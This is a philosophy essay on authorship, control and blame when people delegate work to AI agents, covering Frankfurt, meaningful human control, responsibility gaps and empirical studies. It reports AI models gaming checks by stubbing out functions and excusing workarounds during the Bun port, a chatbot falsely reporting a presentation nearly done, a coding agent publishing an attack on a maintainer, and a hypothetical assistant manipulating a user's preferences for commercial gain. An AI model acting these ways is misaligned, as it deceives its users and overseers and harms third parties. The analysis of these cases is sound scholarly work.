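In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney apply Anscombe's concept of practical knowledge to AI. Practical knowledge is the knowledge people have of their intentional acts without observing them. By Zhang and Varshney's criteria, someone who acts intentionally can also explain, without observation, why she is doing it.

In their example, a man drawing a robot in pencil can say why he is moving the pencil and why he wants to draw a robot. Then he has an AI tool generate the robot's arm. If asked why the arm is shaded that way, he can say only that the AI rendered it like that. Watercolour also runs in ways a painter doesn't choose, but he could explain those effects through his technique. Knowing more about the software wouldn't necessarily help the man. A complete description of the computation might still contain nothing he recognises as a reason for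 shading an arm, just as a description of his neurons wouldn't explain why he likes robots.

The example supports the condition, since the shading doesn't seem to be the man's choice. But the condition would rule out almost all action if it applied to every detail. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) discusses someone who lifts her leg by 12 centimetres when she kicks a ball. She didn't know the figure, but she wouldn't deny that she meant to do whatever kicking the ball required. Like Ruth in case (c), she knows her act under a broad description but not under a detailed one. However, Ruth might have cared about the day of her flight, whereas no one kicking a ball cares about the 12 centimetres.

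Even under the broad description, the condition can require too much. Davidson imagined a man pressing hard on a sheet of paper to make ten carbon copies. The man doubts that all ten are coming out, but if they are, he is making them intentionally. Someone who sends an agent to buy a ticket for a nearly sold-out concert is in much the same position. She knows what she is trying to do, and perhaps the condition shouldn't require more than that.

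A person can also make up for missing knowledge by relying on someone who has it. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but he can explain what he is doing by pointing to what the crew is doing. Zhang and Varshney argue that no one can defer to an AI system in this way, because it isn't conscious and so can't take part in giving and receiving reasons.

Ruth, however, is more like the captain than the sailor, because she knows the purpose of the trip but not the details. Suppose the agent's log records that it chose Wednesday because no Thursday flight would land before her talk. That explanation connects the choice to her purpose, and it isn't clear why the software would have to be conscious for it to help her. She should worry more about whether the explanation is true, since a language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in the choice.

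### Being able to intervene

Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is content with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt thinks the driver is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so fairly effectively.

The philosopher Alfred Mele replies that the driver must at least have an intention to coast, and that this intention explains what he does. Di Nucci answers that the driver may intend only to get home, and lets the car roll because rolling doesn't interfere with that. If that is right, Ruth could guide a booking without forming an intention about every train, as long as she was watching and could stop it.

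Mele also offered two counterexamples, which Carter (2023) describes in *The Coast is Not Clear*. In one, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver if he decided to brake. He never decides to, so the demon leaves him alone, and he seems to be coasting on purpose even though he couldn't have intervened. In the other, a reckless driver has resolved to keep rolling whatever happens. He is also coasting on purpose, even though he isn't prepared to intervene.

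Carter answers the example of the reckless driver by treating preparedness as an ability. If the driver's family were standing in the road, he might abandon his resolution, and his brakes would work. Frankfurt has a harder time dismissing the demon, because he argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for an act even if they couldn't have done otherwise. In another paper, Di Nucci concludes that this argument and the guidance view are incompatible.

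An ordinary letter also fails to meet the condition. Ruth can't get it back once she has mailed it, but sending it is entirely her doing. She decided what it said and who would receive it before she lost control of it. When she sends her sentence in case (c), nearly everything about the trip is still undecided. The power to intervene therefore matters more when a person has decided less in advance.

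Ruth must also be able to use her power to cancel. Suppose the agent shows each purchase for four seconds beside a "cancel" button, but she needs thirty seconds to check her calendar. Or suppose it gives her an hour but shows her only fare codes she can't interpret. The button doesn't make her much like Frankfurt's driver in either case, because she lacks the time or the understanding to use it well. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) makes the same point about operators who press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

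When people judge responsibility, they seem to give weight to the mere power to step in. *In the loop, out of sync* reports an experiment in which 260 people read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient died. They rated a nurse's responsibility about the same whether the system needed her approval or she only stepped in when necessary. Their ratings were very different when she had neither role. The result fits Frankfurt's view that someone can be in control without steering, though responsibility for a death isn't the same as authorship.

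### Responding to the right reasons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force but had no detailed account of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, which they adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for everyday acts.

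Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The idea also draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not have held it if it had been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

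A similar test can show whether a travel agent program tracks Ruth's reasons. She runs her request once as it stands, and then ten more times, changing one preference each time. In one run she would rather take a train than fly, in another she wants a hotel on a quiet street, and in a third she has to be home by Thursday night. System A changes the plan in the way the new preference calls for in nine of the ten runs, while system B does so in two, when she changes the price limit and the return date.

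If Ruth's real preferences happen to match what system B would have booked anyway, both systems give her the same flight and the same room. She can't tell from the booking that B didn't use most of what she told it. She could learn more by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the commission a hotel pays. If B then moves her to another hotel, it is tracking someone else's reasons.

If Ruth's brother Paul is travelling with her, and the one preference that system A ignores is space for his hoist, its nine successes are of little use to them. Ten runs is also a small sample, since a system with an even chance of following each preference would score two or less in about one test in eighteen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers have to set a threshold for how responsive a system must be, and that the threshold should vary with the setting. A hospital robot, for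 example, should respond more readily to a person's distress than a shop robot.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately react to her, for example with blame, because of those effects. Otherwise, the two kinds of understanding can end up in different people. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the engineers in Ruth's case might know that the agent often misreads calendars but assume that users check, while Ruth accepts responsibility for her trip but assumes that the agent has read her calendar correctly.

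If a system meets the tracking and tracing conditions, some human is in control of it, but not necessarily the user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers, programmers or legislators. System B might therefore be under meaningful human control by the company rather than by Ruth. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) finds an ambiguity in existing accounts and tries to make the framework easier for designers to apply. For a question about authorship, designers would above all have to specify whose reasons the system should track.

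The two conditions also seem to affect people's views of designers more than of users. In a second experiment on the hospital case, with 520 participants, *In the loop, out of sync* compared systems that met both conditions with systems that didn't. Whether a system met the conditions changed how much responsibility people assigned to the IT staff and the hospital's board, but had no significant effect on their ratings of the nurse.

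Tracking isn't enough for authorship. Suppose Paul knows his sister so well that a plan of his would follow her preferences in all ten runs, and he organises her trip as a surprise. The plan tracks her reasons perfectly, but Paul is its author. Tracking isn't always necessary either. A coin toss responds to none of a person's reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important question this way can't blame the coin, because she knew she was relying on chance. Ruth would be in a similar position if she knew what system B ignored and used it anyway. But if she believes it is following her preferences, she hasn't chosen to let it ignore them.

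### Endorsing what one wants

People also have preferences that they would rather not act on. Frankfurt argued in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" that persons are distinctive because they can have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. Norris considers the essay widely influential but thinks some of its dilemmas are self-imposed. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) described taking ourselves seriously as refusing to accept ourselves "just as we come".

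This helps explain why an agent can fail by tracking the wrong desire. Suppose Ruth is trying to drink less, but her past bookings show that she likes hotels with good bars. An agent that learns from her behaviour finds her another hotel with a good bar. It has followed one of her desires, but she could reasonably complain that it wasn't the one she wanted to act on.

Still, people can author acts they don't endorse. A smoker who hates his habit lights the cigarette himself. The act is less self-directed because he doesn't endorse it, but it remains his.

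Endorsement is least convincing as a test when an assistant shapes the desires it then serves. Over six months, Ruth's assistant mentions how tiring night trains are, shows her airport hotels first and plays down flight delays, because the company that makes it earns more from flights. She comes to prefer flying, and on reflection she is content with this preference. The assistant then books a flight. Ruth wanted to make the trip, knows what the assistant is booking and could cancel. The assistant would switch to a train if she changed her mind, and she endorses the desire it satisfies. All five conditions hold, even though the company arranged for her to want the flight.

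Frankfurt accepted consequences of this kind. He thought that if people identify with what moves them, it doesn't matter how they came to do so. This view has some appeal, since everybody's preferences have causes, and Ruth might never have liked trains if her father hadn't. But Fischer and Ravizza's theory, on which tracing is based, has an ownership condition that excludes manipulation. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put it, a manipulated person's behaviour responds to someone's reasons but not to her own. Taylor argues in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes* (2010) that neither Frankfurt's condition nor Fischer and Ravizza's conditions are enough for responsibility.

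One way to distinguish the assistant from Ruth's father is to ask whether her preference would survive learning how she acquired it. The preference is more plausibly her own if she would still prefer flying after finding out why the assistant kept mentioning night trains than if she would feel cheated and go back to trains. The test can fail, because an assistant that is good at shaping her tastes may also be able to shape her reaction to finding out. It still explains why hidden influence is more troubling than a friend's open recommendation.

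Approval can also come too late. When Ruth reads the confirmation in case (c), she may find that Wednesday suits her. Being pleased with a choice doesn't make it one's own, although a principal who ratifies a bargain becomes bound by it. Whether the choice becomes partly hers depends on what she can still do. If the ticket is refundable, keeping it is a decision, and from then on the Wednesday flight is partly her doing. If it isn't, she is approving something she can't change. A photographer who takes 300 pictures and prints one also approves it afterwards, but choosing that picture is a large part of her work.

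### One engineer and a million lines of code

A large software project from 2026 tests all five conditions. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and its command-line tool has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes in Bun. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

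In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in eleven days in May. He used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, so his report also advertises his employer's product. But the port is real, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Claude Code, a program that uses Bun.

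Sumner says, "I rewrote Bun in Rust," but some would dispute that description. In an online discussion also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a commenter objected that he had merged the new code into the main project with no human review.

He did more than ask for a translation. He decided to replace everything at once, and to keep the old structure so that people who knew the Zig code could follow the Rust. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and had it write the results down as a guide. He tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each piece, and at least two others checked it for faults.

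Two minutes into the full run, the copies began interfering with one another's work, so he had Claude change their instructions. Later he found they were getting code to compile by replacing functions with empty stubs. They were also writing long comments to excuse their workarounds, and he told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The table applies the five conditions to the port, its design and its individual lines.

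| Condition | The port as a whole | Its design | A typical line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end was his own | Yes | Yes | Only as part of the whole |
| He knew what he was doing | Yes | Largely, since he helped to work out the guide and read it | No, unless he read the line |
| He could intervene | Yes, until he merged it | Yes, and he did | Only if he noticed it among a million others |
| The work responded to his reasons | Mostly, after corrections | Mostly, after corrections | Usually |
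| He endorsed it | Yes, by merging it | Yes | Only as part of the whole |

Sumner is the author of the port on almost any reasonable view. The episode with the stubs resembles the preference test. He asked for code that compiled, and he got code that met the request as worded but not his reason for making it. After he changed one instruction, the problem disappeared within a few hours. He could also check whether the new program behaved like the old one, because Bun's tests make over a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. He made sure the tests were running and merged the code only when all of them passed.

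He endorsed the code late. According to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, he told critics on 5 May that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out". He merged it nine days later. But he could still have thrown it out, so his approval was more like the photographer's choice of a print than Ruth's pleasure in a ticket she can't return. The software's success did change what he wanted, by giving him a reason he could check. It also served a wish he already had, since he had long been tired of worrying about crashes.

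The design is also Sumner's, though he shares it with his colleagues and Claude. Much of it was already in the Zig code that he and his colleagues had written, and he chose to preserve it. Claude contributed to the guide and worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. When Sumner wanted to divide the program into about 100 packages, Claude worked out where some of the most entangled code should go.

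Sumner isn't the author of each line. The finished port added 1,009,272 lines, and at the peak Claude was writing about 1,300 a minute. Reading them at one line a second would take 280 hours, more than the 264 hours in eleven days. Sumner reports that he read a lot of the code beside the original, so the commenter's "no human review" is too strong, but he can't have known or approved every line. One line set a storage size to a placeholder of 64, where the original had used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. The team has since fixed this fault and the 18 other known faults that the port introduced.

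Some of the lines have other human authors. Sumner prints a sample to show how similar the Zig and Rust versions are, and a comment about TypeScript appears word for word in both, so whoever wrote it for the Zig version is still its author.

Counting contributions would give a misleading picture of Sumner's part in the work. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, one person's analysis of the project's history, traces 88 of the 6,502 recorded changes to Sumner's own computer, which would make his share a little over 1 per cent. But those 88 include work on the architecture and the final merge, and he made many of his decisions by instructing Claude, which may not appear in the count.

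### Which conditions an author needs

Two of the conditions look necessary in their weaker forms. The end has to be the author's own, even if someone else suggested it, and she has to know what she is trying to do under some description that fits the outcome. If either condition fails, she may have caused or allowed the outcome, but she isn't its author. She needs control only in the sense that she must have settled something that mattered. She may lose the power to intervene long before the outcome arrives, as in the example of the letter. For the choices she leaves open, the device must track her reasons, unless she knows and accepts that it won't. Endorsement isn't necessary for authorship, though it makes an act more self-directed.

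Knowledge, control and tracking come in degrees, and more of one can partly make up for less of another. Ruth could let system A choose the hotel with little checking, but she would have to check almost everything system B did. If she had specified the train, the hotel and the dates herself, she would hardly need to supervise either system.

Meeting the five conditions isn't enough to make someone an author, because Ruth meets them all after the assistant has shaped her taste for flying. It probably helps to add a sixth, that the person would keep the relevant preferences if they knew how they had acquired them. Meeting all six seems to be enough, but only under the descriptions of the outcome for which the person meets them. Sumner meets them for "porting Bun to Rust" but not for "setting the storage size to 64". Someone can also meet all six without being the only author, as the design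 of the port shows.

In case (c), Ruth is therefore the author of getting a trip to Ghent booked, but not of choosing Wednesday. If the agent had asked her about Wednesday before paying, and she had checked her calendar and agreed, she would have been the author of that choice too.

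## Who gets the blame and the credit

Ruth didn't choose Wednesday, but she may still deserve some blame for the choice. It made her miss a dinner, and her hosts can point out that she could have kept her calendar up to date or told the agent to ask before it paid. But if the agent also found her a lovely hotel at half the usual price, it would be odd to congratulate her for finding it.

Authorship, blame and credit can also be separate in other ways. A surgeon who operates well and still loses the patient is the author of the operation but isn't to blame for the death. Hanna Leitner deserves some credit for books that her students wrote, although she isn't their author. Most acts that people author, such as posting a letter, earn them neither praise nor blame.

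### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument about blame and machines comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary devices. The operator can learn from the manual what a machine will do, which gives her control over it, so she is responsible for the results if she runs it as directed. If the machine does something the manual doesn't cover, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

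Machines that learn while in use don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The engineers couldn't have removed all such errors in advance either, because the system learns by making them.

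Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers built it to make choices they couldn't foresee, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target. And punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Combined, the two papers give this argument:

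1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee what it might do.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a sufficiently autonomous machine have that control over everything it does.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.
5. Someone ought to be responsible for that harm.
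6. So there is a responsibility gap.

Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and will have to change its moral practice and its laws. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong. He holds that we owe it even to our enemies to have someone answer for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who made that decision and why.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough understanding to bear the blame. The comparison may help his critics more than him, since people severely blame commanders who send children into battle. Sparrow could reply that the commanders are guilty of using children, not of each killing a child then chooses to commit, but the victims' relatives would still have someone to accuse.

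### Carelessness, risk, office and accident

Critics of the argument often reply that someone was careless. Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers deserve blame, and Matthias allows that the lifts' maker might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning. The objection goes further than either of them takes it. The engineers could have foreseen that somebody might wait too long without foreseeing which executive would wait on which floor. A rule that no call may go unanswered for more than five minutes would have prevented the harm, whatever the lifts had learned. Yao discusses a legal version of this objection, which holds that AI failures are foreseeable as a class even when no one could have predicted a particular one. Yao agrees that this can establish a duty of care, but doubts that it shows how to divide the fault when several parties had that duty.

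Sometimes a machine harms someone when nobody was careless. Matthias describes a program for detecting lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that it would raise more false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a terrifying diagnosis is harmed, even though the designers made a sensible choice.

Johannes Himmelreich's reply covers such cases. As Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he argues that a commander who has no control over a particular harm may still control the risk of it. Suppose an officer knows that a weapon attacks the wrong target on one mission in 50, and she sends it on 100 missions. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 87 per cent, so she can hardly call it unforeseeable. Sparrow considers a similar view, which treats the weapon like artillery, whose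 users accept that some shells will miss. He finds this strange, because people value the weapon for choosing its own targets, and unfair to an officer who didn't choose them. But Himmelreich can hold her responsible for accepting the risk even though she didn't choose the target. She has to justify the risk, and if it was reasonable, she may have done nothing wrong.

Responsibility can also come with a position. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous robots do. Nyholm similarly holds that whoever directs a joint action answers for it. A volunteer has less reason than Sparrow's officer to complain of unfairness, and the victims would know whom to approach. But a father who pays his son's speeding fine doesn't become guilty of speeding.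 Someone who accepts responsibility in advance can likewise owe an explanation, an apology and compensation without deserving the blame.

Other critics reject the fifth premise, that someone ought to be responsible. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Perhaps we should treat the healthy patient's false diagnosis the same way and just make sure she gets help. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he thinks it matters if a weapon by its nature *typically* leaves nobody to blame. He is right that "it was an accident" is a poor excuse for a policy, even if it excuses one false alarm. Someone decided to use the program on thousands of patients, and that person can explain whether the benefits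 justified it.

People may want to punish somebody even after a plain accident. John Danaher describes a "retribution gap" when there is a general desire to find someone who deserves to suffer but no suitable candidate. Steven Kraaijeveld replies that our intuitions about retribution can't justify blaming anyone. This seems correct, but Danaher's point is still an important warning, because people who strongly want to punish may choose whoever was nearest.

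Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older one. Most writers in the debate assume that people must first be responsible, through control and knowledge, before others may hold them responsible. The philosopher Peter Strawson reversed the order in 1962, making responsibility depend on practices such as resentment and gratitude. Daniel Tigard, who follows him, sees no gap, since people can adapt their practices to new machines. But a practice can be wrong. Toddlers wouldn't become responsible if everyone began to blame them. Strawson's followers usually answer that blame must also be fitting, but it is hard to say when blame fits without mentioning what the person knew and could control.

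The replies leave a much smaller responsibility gap than Matthias and Sparrow described. It contains cases in which everyone took proper care and ran only reasonable risks, yet calling the harm an accident still seems inadequate. These may include a killing in war, but surely not a missed meeting.

### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2021), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, describe the reverse problem, in which a machine helps produce something good but no human has done enough for it to count as their achievement. They think this matters because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful. On their account, the degree of a person's achievement depends roughly on the value of the result, how the person's own actions brought it about, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether they took it on voluntarily. The table applies these criteria to Ruth's exhibition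 about Hanna.

| Criterion | Ruth does the work | An agent does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | A modest exhibition, nearly all her own work | Perhaps a better exhibition, but her part in it may add little |
| Her actions brought it about | Her research and judgement explain why it is good | Its quality depends mostly on choices she didn't make |
| Cost to her | Months of evenings | A few hours of instructions |
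| Voluntariness | She chose to do it | The same, unless her university makes her use the agent and follow its plan |

Automation weakens the second and third criteria most directly. It may raise the value of the result, and it threatens voluntariness mainly when an employer imposes it. But the difficulty can also shift to other parts of the work. In Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, for example, planning the translation and supervising the copies of Claude were hard to do well. Better tools can also let people attempt harder tasks. An achievement gap opens when a machine takes over the difficult part of a job and the person finds nothing equally demanding to do instead.

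An achievement gap also hurts different people from a responsibility gap. Relatives may feel they have lost something they were owed if nobody is to blame for a death. A new drug helps patients just as much when nobody deserves praise for it, so the loss falls on the people who would have liked to discover it.

### Why blame is easier to earn

A person who uses a machine can receive little credit for what it does well but a lot of blame for what it does badly. Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that this is often appropriate. Users of a language model can't take full credit for the good text it produces, but they can deserve blame if they use the model to spread misinformation or don't check its output carefully.

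Suppose Jonas and Mira each spend ten minutes getting a model to write a leaflet about a painkiller, and neither reads the result closely. Jonas's leaflet is clear and accurate and helps many patients. Mira's gives a dose for children that is ten times too high. Jonas deserves hardly any praise as a writer, because he contributed little of the knowledge and effort that a good leaflet takes. But Mira deserves serious blame for failing to check hers, however little she put into writing it.

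This comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets credit for writing against blame for not checking. Jonas was as careless as Mira, but luckier. If he had spent two hours comparing every figure with a reliable source, he would deserve credit for that. The asymmetry is smaller if we judge both people on their checking, but it doesn't disappear, because checking a medical leaflet is a duty, and people usually get less praise for doing their duty than blame for neglecting it. Editors and pharmacists have always been in this position. Language models put many more people in it, since anyone can now be responsible for pages they didn't write.

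*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. They read about someone who produced a beneficial or harmful text with an ordinary language model, with a personalised model trained further on that person's own earlier writing, or without AI. Participants generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for beneficial texts than they gave users of the ordinary one. For harmful texts, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants. British participants blamed people more for using either kind of model than for using none.

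The extra credit makes sense if participants counted the earlier writing as part of the work. Blame barely changed, which is also reasonable because a user has to check a text for harm whichever model wrote it. But the experiment measured what people think others deserve, and they could be wrong. A model can imitate someone's style without having her judgement, so the participants may have been too generous to its users.

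### A personal attack that nobody wrote

One example of the asymmetry is the coding agent that published a post attacking a software maintainer after he rejected its fix. According to Yao, who relies on the maintainer's report, the agent's operator gave it broad freedom, wrote only minimal prompts and didn't review the post before it went online.

The operator probably did not author the attack. It served no purpose the operator is known to have had, and the operator neither knew what was in the post nor decided anything specific about it. But the operator did decide to let software publish remarks about real people without anyone reading them first. That decision looks careless, even though nobody could have predicted this particular post. If the agent's fix had been excellent and the maintainer had accepted it, few people would have credited the operator with great programming skill.

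Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much freedom he or she knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs. The developer may be mainly liable if the software could publish damaging claims without specific permission or review. Since there are plausible people to blame, the case isn't a clear responsibility gap. The maintainer could still feel that something is missing. A person who writes a vicious post about someone is guilty of malice, but the operator and the developer may be guilty only of carelessness. If so, and if the agent was incapable of malice, then no one acted out of spite, even though the attack on the maintainer was spiteful.

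### A disputed discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic credited its model, Claude, with a share in a scientific discovery, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times then reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

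Both claims may be true. "Helped discover" could mean that Claude found something the group had missed, or that it put into words what the group's results already implied. In the second case, nearly all the credit for the science belongs to the Copenhagen group. A clear record of what the researchers gave the model, and what it produced before and after, would do more to settle the question than arguing about whether machines can make discoveries.

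If Claude did contribute a new and important idea, the group would still deserve credit for the work that made the idea possible, and for recognising its value if they did, but not for having it. Anthropic's engineers would deserve credit for building a system that could produce the idea, but not for the idea itself, just as a lens maker deserves credit for a good microscope but not for what others discover with it. Claude doesn't clearly meet Danaher and Nyholm's criteria, because it is doubtful that it sacrificed anything for the work or took it on voluntarily, so part of the discovery might be nobody's achievement.

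Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people describe the work, because crediting Claude with a discovery helps to advertise it. That doesn't make Anthropic's claim false, but a company that accepts praise for what its system does by itself has little basis for denying responsibility when the system does harm.

### Agency spread across a network

Some writers think it is a mistake to look for a single responsible party. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, describe agency as emerging from the relations between people, machines and organisations, and call this co-agency. They illustrate it with Noah, a boy who compulsively washes his hands. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate variability and skin conductance. When his stress rises, the wristband gently signals him to use the techniques he has learned in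 therapy.

The wristband's effect on Noah depends on its sensors and software, his therapists, his family and Noah himself. His parents might notice which situations set it off and start keeping him away from them. The therapists would regard that as harmful because it would reinforce his anxiety, but nobody would have intended it. Kropp and Renner conclude that no single party can take full responsibility for what such a network does. They also see a danger in this, because therapists, technicians and families may each assume that some other person or institution will take responsibility. Among other safeguards, they want Noah to remain able to make decisions without the device, and his therapists to be able to judge his progress with or without its data.

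The danger is serious because "I was only one part of it" is true of everyone involved. But blaming one person doesn't reduce the blame another deserves. Suppose a technician and a therapist both know that the wristband gives false readings for children, and either could stop its use. If neither does, each is fully to blame for failing to act. Kropp and Renner's account explains how harm arises, and who should prevent it in future, more convincingly than it shows who deserves blame afterwards.

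*From Assistants to Agents*, an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, also treats action as spread across people, AI systems and institutions, but tries to keep track of who is accountable for it. *Behind the Paper*, by the same author, warns that accountability can erode because roles blur, even though humans are still present. *From Fear to Framework* turns the article's four dimensions into questions about who starts an action, what kinds of decisions someone has delegated, who can review or stop those decisions, and who is accountable for the outcome.

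For the attack on the maintainer, the first three questions have fairly clear answers. The operator started the agent, and the agent started the post. The operator delegated decisions that included what to publish about other people. The operator could have read the post first but didn't. The fourth question is disputed, and the framework doesn't answer it. Still, the operator could have asked all four before switching the agent on, and would have seen that nobody was going to read the agent's writing before it was published.

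*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) rejects the idea that machine autonomy is the source of the problem. It compares AI systems with artificial servants of legend, such as the Golem and the giant Talos, and places responsibility "unambiguously in human actors and institutions". This is a useful corrective to blaming the machine, but "unambiguously" is too strong, because we can be sure that only humans are to blame for Noah's treatment without knowing which ones.

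### "The machine did it"

A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, rules out one version of this excuse. Yao explains that it bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from citing the system's autonomous operation as a defence in its own right. If the maintainer sued in California, neither the operator nor the developer could escape liability just by showing that the agent had decided by itself to write the post.

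Under the law, a company can't reduce its liability simply by giving its machine more freedom. The maintainer would still have to prove his case, and the defendants could dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how much of the fault was someone else's. The law also doesn't refute the responsibility-gap argument, since legislators can decide who may have to pay without showing that anyone had the control that Matthias requires for fair blame.

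The operator could still blame the developer because the software published the post without asking for confirmation, and the developer could blame the operator for not reading it. Settling the dispute would depend largely on records of the instructions, permissions and warnings, which the developer may control. Yao therefore proposes letting courts hold missing or selective logs against whoever was in charge of keeping them.

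## What studies of people working with AI show

Two of the largest studies of how people share work with AI draw on conversations held by Anthropic, and other researchers have run experiments, surveys and long interviews. Their results are hard to combine because researchers use "agency" to mean different things. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, reviewed 134 papers on people creating things with AI and noted that researchers often confuse agency with control. Their own definition of agency includes both starting an action intentionally and the experience of directing it. A reported gain in "agency" may therefore be a gain in range, in self-direction or only in the sense of agency.

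### Feeling in charge

Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but people may report what they think they should have felt. Psychologists therefore looked for an indirect measure. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and his colleagues had people press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later, and asked them when each event had happened. People placed the key press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, so the interval seemed shorter than it was. When the researchers made the finger twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the two events seemed further apart. Psychologists call the shortening intentional binding, and many take a stronger effect to indicate a stronger sense of agency.

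In 2012, Bruno Berberian and his colleagues tested how flight automation affects the sense of agency. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other traffic, while an autopilot did varying amounts of the deciding and steering. They also estimated the time between an action and its result, which tends to seem longer when people feel less agency. The more the autopilot did, the longer the interval seemed and the less control people said they had. Automation can therefore weaken the sense of agency by degrees. But the experiment measured only the feeling of agency, since the researchers set the goal of avoiding a collision at every level of automation.

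Intentional binding is of limited use for studying AI agents. The psychologist Marc Buehner has argued that the effect comes from believing that one event causes another, whether or not anyone intends it. The effect also concerns very short intervals, whereas Ruth's agent in case (c) might take several minutes to book her trip.

Later research on AI relies more on what people report. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who published text written by AI felt less ownership of it, and young professionals felt they had accomplished less when ChatGPT took the challenge out of their work.

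Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people who used chatbots every day in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. The participants kept diaries and gave interviews, and the researchers observed them at home and at work. The participants most often said that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. They felt better at completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer felt better at dealing with institutions, though a parent in Singapore said that AI had made it possible to judge whether an autistic son's clinicians were competent.

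These feelings persisted after serious failures. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt that AI had taken her from fulfilling "60 percent" of her potential to over 80 percent.

Beacock and colleagues distinguish this feeling of being capable from the feeling of controlling an action, which Berberian measured. Feeling capable is closer to a person's estimate of what she can do. That estimate could be wrong, since a participant who credits AI with her higher pay can't know what she would have earned without it. The researchers also recruited only daily users, so they would have missed people who had tried chatbots and given up. Several of the researchers work for Google.

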